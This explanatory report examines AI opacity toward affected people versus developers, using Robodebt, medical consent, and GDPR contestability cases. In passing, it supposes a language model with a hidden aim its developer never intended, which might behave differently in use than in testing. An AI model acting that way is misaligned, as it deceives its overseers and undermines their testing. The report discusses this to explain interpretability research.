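# AI that is opaque to the people it affects and AI that is opaque to its developers

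## What it means for a system to be opaque to someone

Opacity in artificial intelligence is a lack of knowledge about how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. Many people call it the black box problem. It can arise in two different situations. In the first, a bank turns down a loan because of a computer's score and tells the applicant nothing about the score, although its own staff could quickly look up the reasons. In the second, the score comes from a neural network, a program that learns how to work from data instead of following rules that people wrote, and even the engineers who built it may be unable to say why the applicant scored badly.

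AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The engineers' ignorance clearly matters to alignment because, if they cannot understand a system, they may not notice that it is pursuing aims nobody intended. It is much less clear whether the applicant's ignorance is also an alignment problem, and whether the same remedies would help.

This report refers to four roles. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains a system, including its staff. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses the system on or for other people. An affected person is anyone whose life the system's output changes, even if they have never used the system. An examiner is an outside party with a duty to check the system, such as a regulator, auditor or court. The same organisation can be both developer and deployer.

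### Opacity as a relation

The usual definition comes from the philosophy of science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". So the same program can be opaque to one person and clear to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who does the research or opens the right file. What counts as relevant also varies. One reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification, while another finds it so trivial that it could be left out.

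Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given X's nature, could never know all the relevant elements. He considers most scientific simulations essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since hardly anyone knows all the relevant elements of anything. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, narrows it by asking what each person has to do. A bank teller who does not know that the loan system requires dates of birth in year-month-day order cannot operate it. A regulator who cannot find out whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk cannot police discrimination. For practical purposes, then, a system is opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge of it that their role requires.

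Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, think that engineers' own purposes explain why they often treat neural networks as simply opaque and decision trees, linear models and hand-written rules as simply transparent. They point out that scientists who model human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based programs, because a network shows how something built like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know the mechanism that leads from a mutation to a disease won't learn it from either a neural network or a decision tree. Replacing a neural network with a simple rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will be transparent to the people it affects.

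### Classifications by cause, by person and by question

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identifies three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among readers who have the information but cannot follow it, and the characteristics of machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. The classification is useful because each cause needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy but doesn't help readers who cannot understand what is disclosed, and neither disclosure nor teaching helps if nobody has an explanation to give. Facchini and Termine object that Burrell's scheme focuses too narrowly on the inner workings of the program. They would count ignorance of the training data separately, for instance when a system learns from the open web and nobody can reconstruct which data shaped it.

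A second classification depends on who does not know the reasons for a system's output. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls opacity "shallow" when the institution using the system could find out the reasons but does not pass them on. Müller treats this as a matter of power, and it can occur with any kind of data processing. In "standard" opacity, which Müller ties specifically to machine learning, the experts do not know the reasons either. In "deep" opacity, the experts could not know them even with their best efforts.

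Müller's argument for deep opacity, however, concerns data rather than decisions. An analyst checking whether a medical dataset is anonymous can establish what a given method reveals about it today, but not what a future method will reveal or what will emerge when somebody combines it with a second dataset. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in databases that their owners had released as safe. Müller concludes, among other things, that nobody can give properly informed consent to such uses of data. This argument is persuasive about privacy, but it does not carry over to systems that make decisions. Even if no one can foresee everything a dataset might disclose, an engineer might still be able to find out why a network refused a particular loan. The border between "standard" and "deep" opacity is also blurred, because Müller says that even standard opacity concerns what experts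 can know after research, as well as what they know now. The useful distinction in this scheme for classifying actual decision systems is between shallow and standard opacity.

Zednik sorts opacity by the question a person needs answered, borrowing from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who distinguished levels of explanation for minds and machines. This approach can be applied, for example, to a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone.

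- *What* does it do? The answer is a function *f* from the system's input states to its output states: enter this income, this date of birth and this address, and out comes 0.794.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer is a regularity in the world, *f′*, which the function tracks: people with low incomes have more often failed to repay.
- *How* does it do it? The answer lists the intermediate states through which the system passes on its way from input to output.
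- *Where* does it do it? The answer names the physical components that carry out those steps.

Zednik then assigns the questions to roles. The teller who types in the data asks what. The bank's decision-makers, the examiners and the affected people ask why. Developers ask how and where, because they have to repair and improve the system. Answering how and where requires looking inside the system, while answering why requires "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and works. This implies that an affected person's question might have a good answer even when the developer's has none.

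A story that Zednik retells, but considers probably apocryphal, shows that someone can know what a system does without knowing why. An army trains a network to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The network sorts the photographs correctly, but it does so by tracking the weather, because all the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud.

### Why a trained network is hard for its makers to read

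The developers of a neural network choose its general architecture, the procedure by which it learns and the data it learns from. Training then adjusts a great many numbers, the weights of the connections inside the network, until the outputs are good, so nobody chooses the values of the weights. The developers can print out every weight but learn very little from doing so, because the weights interact in complicated ways and what the network has learned about incomes or trees, for example, is rarely stored in a single number. They often cannot tell in advance whether changing one weight will transform the system's behaviour or make no visible difference. The developers therefore have full access to the system but lack a description of it in terms that a person can use.

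Researchers can sometimes recover part of such a description. One of Zednik's examples is an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that had learned to evaluate nested sums such as (5-((2-3)+7)), reading from left to right. There are at least two ways to do this. A network that works out each bracket as it closes should be holding the value -1 once it has read the 3. A network that keeps a running total and flips the signs as it goes should be holding 6. The researchers trained a second network to read intermediate values off the first one's internal activity, and the values fitted the running total better. Nobody had programmed that strategy, and even for arithmetic this simple, identifying it took a separate experiment with both candidate strategies written down beforehand.

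### Four combinations

Setting deployers and examiners aside for now, a system can be clear or opaque to the people it affects, and clear or opaque to its developers, which gives four combinations.

| | Clear to developers | Opaque to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to affected people | A lender's short points table, printed on every refusal letter | A neural network that reads the handwritten amount on a cheque |
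| Opaque to affected people | Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts | A résumé screener with a racial bias that its maker tried to keep out |

The cheque reader adapts one of Zednik's cases, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the network's output and scores each pixel of the image by how much it contributed. When those scores are drawn as a picture, the important pixels look like a 2. The system printed "2" because the customer wrote a 2, and the customer needs no further reason, even if the engineers still do not understand all the steps in between. This cell is probably the least stable of the four. It relies on the network having learned a pattern that people recognise, but machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people miss.

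The résumé screener comes from *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022). Ted, an imaginary developer, wants a hiring tool free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The tool picks up the same information from names, addresses and colleges, and its recommendations are still biased. Neither Ted nor the applicants know this. A language model with a hidden aim that its developer never intended would go in the same cell.

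Four questions will place most new cases.

- Does anyone know the reason for the output? If not, a duty to disclose achieves nothing until somebody finds out.
- Who knows it? A reason known only to an outside supplier leaves the bank that uses the system as ignorant as its customers.
- Could the people who know it tell the person who needs it? If they could and do not, the opacity is a policy, and somebody can change the policy.
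- Would the hearer be able to use it? A page of weights is an honest answer to an applicant's question and a worthless one.

The answers can change over time and can differ between two affected people with different training, so a case's place in the table depends on the audience and the date.

### Robodebt

Starting in 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The department was both developer and deployer. The scheme used automated arithmetic and no machine learning, so it is a clear example of a system whose failures did not come from engineers being unable to read the program.

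The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The department took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded money back.

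Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, reports all of it correctly, and claims benefit only while out of work. Their yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight. For the 13 fortnights without work, the person reported zero, so the computer counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each.

How much debt this creates depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these are round figures, not Australia's real rates). A person with no earnings in a fortnight was entitled to the full A$500. If A$1,000 of earnings is wrongly attributed to that fortnight, the entitlement drops by half of A$800, to A$100, and the other A$400 becomes an "overpayment". Over 13 such fortnights the overpayments total A$5,200, and the department's 10 per cent penalty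 raises the bill to A$5,720 for someone who owed nothing. The errors do not cancel out over the year, because although the average is lower than the reported income in the fortnights with work, only an average above the reported figure had any consequence in the procedure as the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes it.

Uneven earnings are common among people who claim benefits. An expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging does not suit people without standard full-time hours, or students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The Social Security Act 1991 allowed for uneven earnings by basing entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that help would arrive when they ran out of money.

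The people who received the demands could see almost none of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described their position in an overview that *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged in and confirmed the income figure on the screen because it was what they had earned that year. No one warned them that the department would then spread the figure over the whole period and bill them for the resulting debt.

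Robodebt was opaque to more than the people it affected. The officials who designed it understood it, but some of them kept it unclear to their superiors and others in government. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme and found it consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since concluded that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

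The four questions are easy to answer in this case. The department knew the reason and could have told people. They could have used it too, since anyone who was out of work for half the year can spot the mistake in "we divided your yearly income by 26". Proving the mistake was harder, because the department's demands went back about five years, while its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Spotting the mistake also didn't stop the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the department kept using it.

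Robodebt also counts against Zednik's division of labour. On his account, affected people need to know why a decision was made, meaning which factors mattered, and have little interest in how the calculation runs. The Robodebt letters named the factor, a discrepancy in income. The fault was in one step of the calculation, an arithmetic division, and an explanation that listed only the factors would not have revealed it.

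*Accountability and justice*, the 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for a royal commission, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people, of whom the government pursued about 381,000 for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims and records that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. By then the government's Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

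This kind of opacity could be fixed without inventing anything. The commission recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions. Ted would not have learned from any of these measures what was wrong with the résumé screener, unless an outside expert happened to test it for bias.

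### Whether both are alignment problems

A system can work well even when people don't understand how it works, so neither kind of opacity is an alignment problem by itself. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is *directly* aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is *socially* aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Ted's résumé screener fails the direct test because it was biased and Ted didn't want it to be. Their example of a social failure is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does exactly what Mark wants, but it harms people who never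 agreed to that.

Korinek and Balwit concede that society has no single set of goals. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no general method short of dictatorship turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They therefore settle for a partial ranking, in which a system is socially misaligned only when it goes against a choice on which there is general agreement. This will leave a lot undecided for many AI systems, but it is enough for Robodebt, because Parliament had written into law that entitlement follows actual fortnightly income.

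On this account, each kind of opacity hides a different failure. When developers cannot read a system, they can miss that it is not doing what they intended. When affected people cannot see the reason for a decision, a system can do what its operator wants at their expense, and the people holding the evidence, in this case payslips, do not know it is evidence. Each kind of opacity is only loosely tied to its failure, since Mark's users could learn everything about the recommendation system and Mark could still leave it running, and a rejected applicant might work out that the résumé screener is biased well before Ted does.

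There is a decent case for reserving the word "alignment" for the developers' problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Korinek and Balwit quote, defines a system as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Robodebt was aligned by that standard, because the department wanted savings and the computer performed the division correctly. The fault lay with officials who had chosen an unlawful rule and hidden it. Better methods for interpreting neural networks would not have prevented any of the debt notices. Korinek and Balwit say that direct alignment calls mainly for more robust implementation, while social alignment calls for governance. If the causes and the cures both differ, using one name for both problems is likely to cause confusion, and a company could claim progress on alignment when it had only improved the information it gives people about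 how to complain.

Usage in the field does not support defining alignment by the operator's wishes alone, since the field has never confined itself to a single operator. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists alignment with many people's combined preferences next to alignment with one person's, in a cluster of views from which most approaches draw. A more serious problem with the narrow definition is that it may be unclear who the operator is. Korinek and Balwit note that different parties could create, operate and control a system, and in Robodebt they did. Human Services officials designed and ran the scheme, Cabinet approved it based on a document that left out averaging, and Parliament had made the law it was supposed to apply. The system did what the officials wanted. But it also did something Cabinet had not been told about, which looks much like a failure of direct alignment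 if Cabinet was the operator, and it violated a plain instruction in the statute. Anyone who defines alignment by the operator's wishes has to say which of these parties was the operator. If it was Cabinet or Parliament, the people who received the debt letters were best placed to report that the system had gone wrong.

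## What a person must know in order to consent

Nobody asked the people who received Robodebt letters whether a computer could average their income. Medicine, where a surgeon must ask before operating, has the most developed account of when consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent mainly as a requirement of legitimacy. A doctor generally may not carry out a substantial intervention on an adult who is capable of deciding without her sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even if the intervention would benefit her.

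Four conditions of consent matter for AI. Someone must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them, agree voluntarily, and be able to refuse or change her mind. No legal standard requires doctors to disclose everything. Under the professional standard, they must disclose what practitioners conventionally mention. Under the reasonable-person standard, they must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and under the individual standard, whatever this particular patient would find relevant given her own values.

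### How opacity defeats each condition

Disclosure can fail because a deployer has the facts but does not share them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. According to the paper, patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it makes mistakes, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. The paper draws on validation studies and a deployment guide, not interviews with patients, so practice at particular clinics may be better. But researchers had measured the accuracy of one such program by 2014, and telling patients the results would not have required any progress in interpreting neural networks. Disclosure also fails when neither the deployer nor the developer has the facts.

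People can misunderstand what they are agreeing to even when the disclosure is complete. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which concerns social robots, gives the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that surgeons will take out a whole organ. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents scrolled through its privacy policy in one of six formats, then answered six questions about it and needed five correct answers to pass. The most successful format added a timed slide show of the main terms, but only 41.7 per cent of parents who used it passed at the first attempt. In the three formats that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3 per cent of those who failed consented. The parents may have been careless because less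 was at stake than with a real app. Still, the questions were about ordinary matters such as what the app collects and shares, so making the software clearer to engineers would not have helped.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is invalid when the person giving it doesn't fully understand what was disclosed. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich) describes a standard view on which valid consent requires a person to understand everything the other party has a duty to disclose. Bromwich and Millum (2013) reject this view and argue that consent can be valid without understanding all of it. Others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. That seems too lenient if a doctor can see that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk and doesn't try to explain it again. On any of these views, clicking "I agree" is very poor evidence of understanding, since nearly everyone who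 failed the test also clicked it.

Opacity is less often the cause when consent is involuntary. A borrower with only one possible lender may fully understand how it scores applicants and still have no real choice. Opacity contributes to the lack of choice if the lender also offers assessment by a person but doesn't tell the borrower.

To refuse an AI system or withdraw from it, people must know that it is being used. In Ghana, according to Brown and Yamoah, people who type their symptoms into a chatbot may be unable to tell from the interface that an AI system is assessing their health. People also need an alternative, and in a clinic without a radiologist, refusing the software may mean that nobody reads the image.

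### Whether consent requires knowing how a system works

All of these failures can happen even when developers completely understand the system. Müller argues in four steps that ignorance among the experts also defeats consent.

1. Consent must be informed.
2. Being informed means "knowing at least the main implications of giving that consent".
3. Under opacity, neither the person nor the experts can know those implications.
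4. So she cannot give informed consent.

The weak point is the third step. It is true if the implications include everything that might follow, but then hardly anyone has ever consented to medical treatment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. A patient can consent to lithium because trials and long experience have established what it does for people, how often it harms them and how it compares with other treatments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists generally accept that a person can consent even when nobody yet knows the side effects, as long as they are unknown only because the research is at an early stage.

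Knowing a mechanism, or thinking one knows it, can even mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually proved them wrong. A patient who asked why she needed the operation would have heard a plausible explanation and been worse off for believing it.

Consent therefore requires knowing the purpose, the risks and the alternatives. Knowing the mechanism matters only if it helps a person understand these. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a similar position, the "Validation View", according to which explanation is less necessary when a tool is accurate and reliable.

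Müller's third step is more convincing for open-ended uses of data, whose results nobody can foresee. The law sometimes lets people agree to such uses anyway. Since 2018, US federal regulations have allowed people who donate blood in one medical trial to authorise its use in any future trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a waiver of informed consent, and "waiver" seems the right word, because the donor accepts not knowing what the blood will be used for. Many people would at least want to be told when their data is used. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, 181 of 199 respondents wanted to be notified if anyone used their medical information to build AI tools.

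The comparison with medicines has limits. Lithium does not change from year to year, but a developer can update a model after the trial and a hospital can use it on a different population, so measurements of its risk can go out of date. Test results also predict a model's risk only if it behaves in use as it did in testing. A model with an aim its developer never intended might behave differently, which is one reason researchers look for such aims directly.

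### A risk that nobody has measured

Suppose a program that reads scans misses 3 in 100 tumours overall but 12 in 100 among patients who have had chest surgery, and nobody has tested it separately on those patients. The surgery patients have a tenth of all the tumours, and a radiologist misses 5 in 100 in every group. With these invented figures, 1,000 tumours would divide as follows.

| Patients | Tumours | Missed by the program | Missed by a radiologist |
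|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier chest surgery | 100 | 12 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 18 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 50 |

The hospital tells every patient that the program misses 3 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 5. Both figures are correct across all patients. A woman who has had chest surgery relies on them and chooses the program, which more than doubles the chance that a tumour of hers goes unnoticed. She understood what the hospital told her, nobody hid anything from her, and she agreed freely and could have refused, but she based her decision on a miss rate for the program that was wrong for her.

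Developers can find the problem without reading the network. In a test on 50 tumours from the group, the program should miss about six, whereas a miss rate of 3 in 100 would produce one or two. A test on only 10 tumours could mislead them, because the program has a 28 per cent chance of missing none. Knowing which group to test is harder, because twenty yes-or-no facts about patients and scanners define more than a million possible groups. If the developers could see that the network relied on the shape of the ribs, for example, they would have a reason to test it on patients whose ribs a surgeon had cut. Opacity to developers can therefore undermine a patient's consent, even though she doesn't need to know how the network works.

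### Whether admitting ignorance repairs consent

The hospital could tell her that nobody has tested the program on people who have had chest surgery. This would remove much of the problem with her consent, because she could then ask for a radiologist. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a patient with poor comprehension can still give valid consent if she knows that it is poor and prefers the treatment anyway. The same reasoning seems to apply to things that the experts don't know either.

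However, the admission has to be specific, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her choose between the program and the radiologist. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a procedure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI is assisting, and the patient reads a short label with warnings about particular groups, such as that performance may differ in patients over 75. The patient then explains in her own words what the AI adds and where its limits are, and she can choose human-only review without penalty. This would work well for the woman with chest surgery if somebody had noticed the gap. A label should probably also list the groups the developer did test, since no one can list the groups they have not thought of.

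The ignorance must also be honest. Bioethicists excuse ignorance that is due to the early stage of research. A developer that could check 50 scans but chooses not to doesn't have that excuse, and when it says "we do not know," it is closer to withholding the answer.

In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, one member of the public thought that people should have a choice while hospitals are still testing AI, but not once it is proven. That rule is sensible for a technology as a whole but harder to apply to a single patient, because a program can be proven for most people and still be unproven for her.

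It is unclear how many patients would act on such an admission. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. Respondents preferred AI trained on data that represented the US population. But they were about as willing to choose AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people as AI with no information about its training. Perhaps they took the missing information as a bad sign, or did not see why the training data should matter to them.

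### What patients want to know

Courts that apply the reasonable-person standard must consider what patients would find pertinent, so surveys of patients are relevant evidence. Many patients start with little knowledge of AI. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, only 43 per cent of 313 patients at a US safety-net hospital, which serves people regardless of their ability to pay, had heard of AI that diagnoses disease. About 5 per cent of those invited responded, so the true figure could be quite different.

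When researchers ask people to choose, evidence about risk strongly affects their choices. In the rash experiment, AI that outperformed a specialist raised the chance that a respondent would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with AI that did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients mock labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Good performance, oversight by a clinician, regulatory approval and an account of what the AI added to usual care all increased trust and acceptance. Details of data privacy and safety management mattered less. Neither experiment varied whether patients received an explanation of the AI's reasoning,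 so neither can show how much they would have valued one.

For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries in 2023. Of those who answered the question about explanations, 70.2 per cent preferred accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path to more accurate AI without one. Patients were not told how large the difference in accuracy was, so they could not tell whether they were giving up one correct diagnosis in ten or one in ten thousand. By contrast, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of UK citizens' juries in which between 86 and 92 per cent of jurors chose accuracy over explanation in health care when they had to pick one, though they tended to favour explanation in areas such as criminal justice.

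Patients also disagree about whether doctors need to tell them that they use AI. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* compared asking permission to use AI with asking permission to use a particular suture.

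*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible compromise. Members of patient advisory councils at a US hospital network strongly supported telling all patients how AI is used in their care (4.48 on a five-point scale) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). The paper proposes three levels, in which clinicians disclose the use of AI, seek the patient's assent or obtain full consent, depending on the clinical risk and how much control the patient should have. This resembles existing medical practice, where a nurse needs much less extensive consent to take blood than a surgeon needs to operate.

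### Knowing which of one's own acts change the outcome

The jurors' different answers for hospitals and courts are reasonable if people use explanations for different things. A patient mostly wants the tumour found, while someone facing a decision about bail or a job may want to know what to do differently. Vaassen bases an argument on this second need in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022).

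Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. To grasp one, she must know what caused the outcome and how changing that cause would change the outcome. People use this knowledge to shape their lives, for instance when they study for a degree because employers want it. If people can't tell what affects a system's life-changing decisions, they lose some of their ability to plan, which Vaassen counts as a loss of autonomy.

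GOV-1 is an imaginary program that selects candidates for every government job. It is more reliable than any human panel, applicants can demand reconsideration by another system, and the government is accountable for its mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs applicants' questionnaire answers. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union for an extra mathematics course. She could know enough to consent to the program, including its purpose, its error rate and the alternatives, and still lack this knowledge, which she needs for autonomy.

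She still doesn't need to know the mechanism. Vaassen asks only for the patterns between inputs and outputs that hold across many applicants, and testers can look for these by varying the inputs without looking inside the program. They may mistake a correlation for a cause. They may also give the wrong advice, since the smallest change to an application isn't always the easiest for the applicant to make. For some people, moving to another postcode may be harder than finding a better-paid job.

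Vaassen's argument also applies to equally opaque human hiring panels, so it does not hold AI to a special standard. A more serious objection is that applicants who know the rule can game it. If GOV-1 favours applicants who joined exchange programmes because independent people tend to join them, publishing this will fill the programmes with people who want government jobs, and the selection will get worse. The argument also offers little help to someone refused because of a fact she can't change, although she might have good reason to contest the decision.

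### Users and people subject to decisions

A user usually has the most control, since she picks the product and can stop using it. When her consent is inadequate, it tends to be because she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. Ma and colleagues tried to address this in three of their formats by making parents who failed the quiz review the material and try again. Parents who failed twice could not consent. Two-thirds of those who retook the quiz improved their scores. This requirement takes time and annoys people, which is easier to justify for a medical chatbot than for a game.

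A person subject to a decision often did not choose the system that made it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, but Article 22(2)(c) allows them if the person explicitly consents. She keeps the right to contest the result, and the regulation also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Ma and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires organisations to prove that a person consented, but does not clearly require them to prove that she understood particular terms.

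To give informed consent under this article, a loan applicant should know what the score decides, how often it wrongly refuses people like her, and whether a human assessor would do better. If the lender has never measured how often the score wrongly refuses such people, it should tell her. Her consent must also be free, which is doubtful if opting out of the automated decision means going without a loan. Withdrawing consent later has limited value, because under the GDPR withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful and so does not undo a refusal.

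Vaassen warned that even minimal human involvement could take a decision outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### People whom nobody asks

Someone who catches tuberculosis from a patient whom the software wrongly cleared may never have been near the clinic, so nobody could have identified her in advance to ask for her consent. If everyone who might catch the disease had a veto, a single refusal would end the screening. Individual consent also gives people little protection when they cannot judge the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about research on anonymised health records, where few patients could assess the security of the data. It suggests legal and technical safeguards, with democratic decisions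 about the remaining risk.

The alternative is collective authorisation, in which a legislature or another public body accepts a risk on behalf of everyone. Governments already do this when they change traffic rules that affect how many people die on the roads, and few people think each citizen must agree. It is better not to call this consent, because voters on the losing side have not agreed to the risk.

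Her lack of agreement matters because a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on somebody else. An assembly that looked only at the totals for the scan reader would approve it, since it misses 30 tumours where radiologists miss 50, and patients with chest surgery would be harmed for everyone else's benefit. A better-informed assembly would send those patients to a radiologist and use the program for the rest, which would reduce the misses to 23. But it could do this only if someone had measured the risk for each group. Collective authorisation still requires information, but the public body needs it instead of the patient. Officials can withhold it from that body too, as they did when the Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging.

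Who sits on the body also matters. Hospitals can consult the public through patient councils, but of the 21 council members Stein and colleagues surveyed, 20 were white and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. Some places have no suitable body. Brown and Yamoah report that as of 2024 no African country had formal AI regulation in force, and that most relied on rules written for conventional medical devices or data protection. A person there who was infected because of a misread X-ray may have had no say as an individual and no regulator equipped to examine the software on her behalf.

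## Contesting an automated decision

People who never agreed to an automated decision may still be able to challenge it afterwards. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone with the power to change it reconsider it. She normally needs all of the following:

1. notice that a system made or influenced the decision
2. reasons that she can understand and dispute
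3. access to the data about her that the system used
4. a reviewer who can change the result
5. a remedy that repairs the harm

In the EU, Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR cover most of this list. If a company relies on the contract or explicit-consent exceptions to Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law, that law must contain its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) gives her the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

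Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble. A dispute over a cheap phone contract has since settled the question.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when she asked why.

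The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the information it had given her did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had given CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

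The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, while the profiling actually used had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if a company could give one that did not match the decision.

The court appointed an expert, who said CK should get at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

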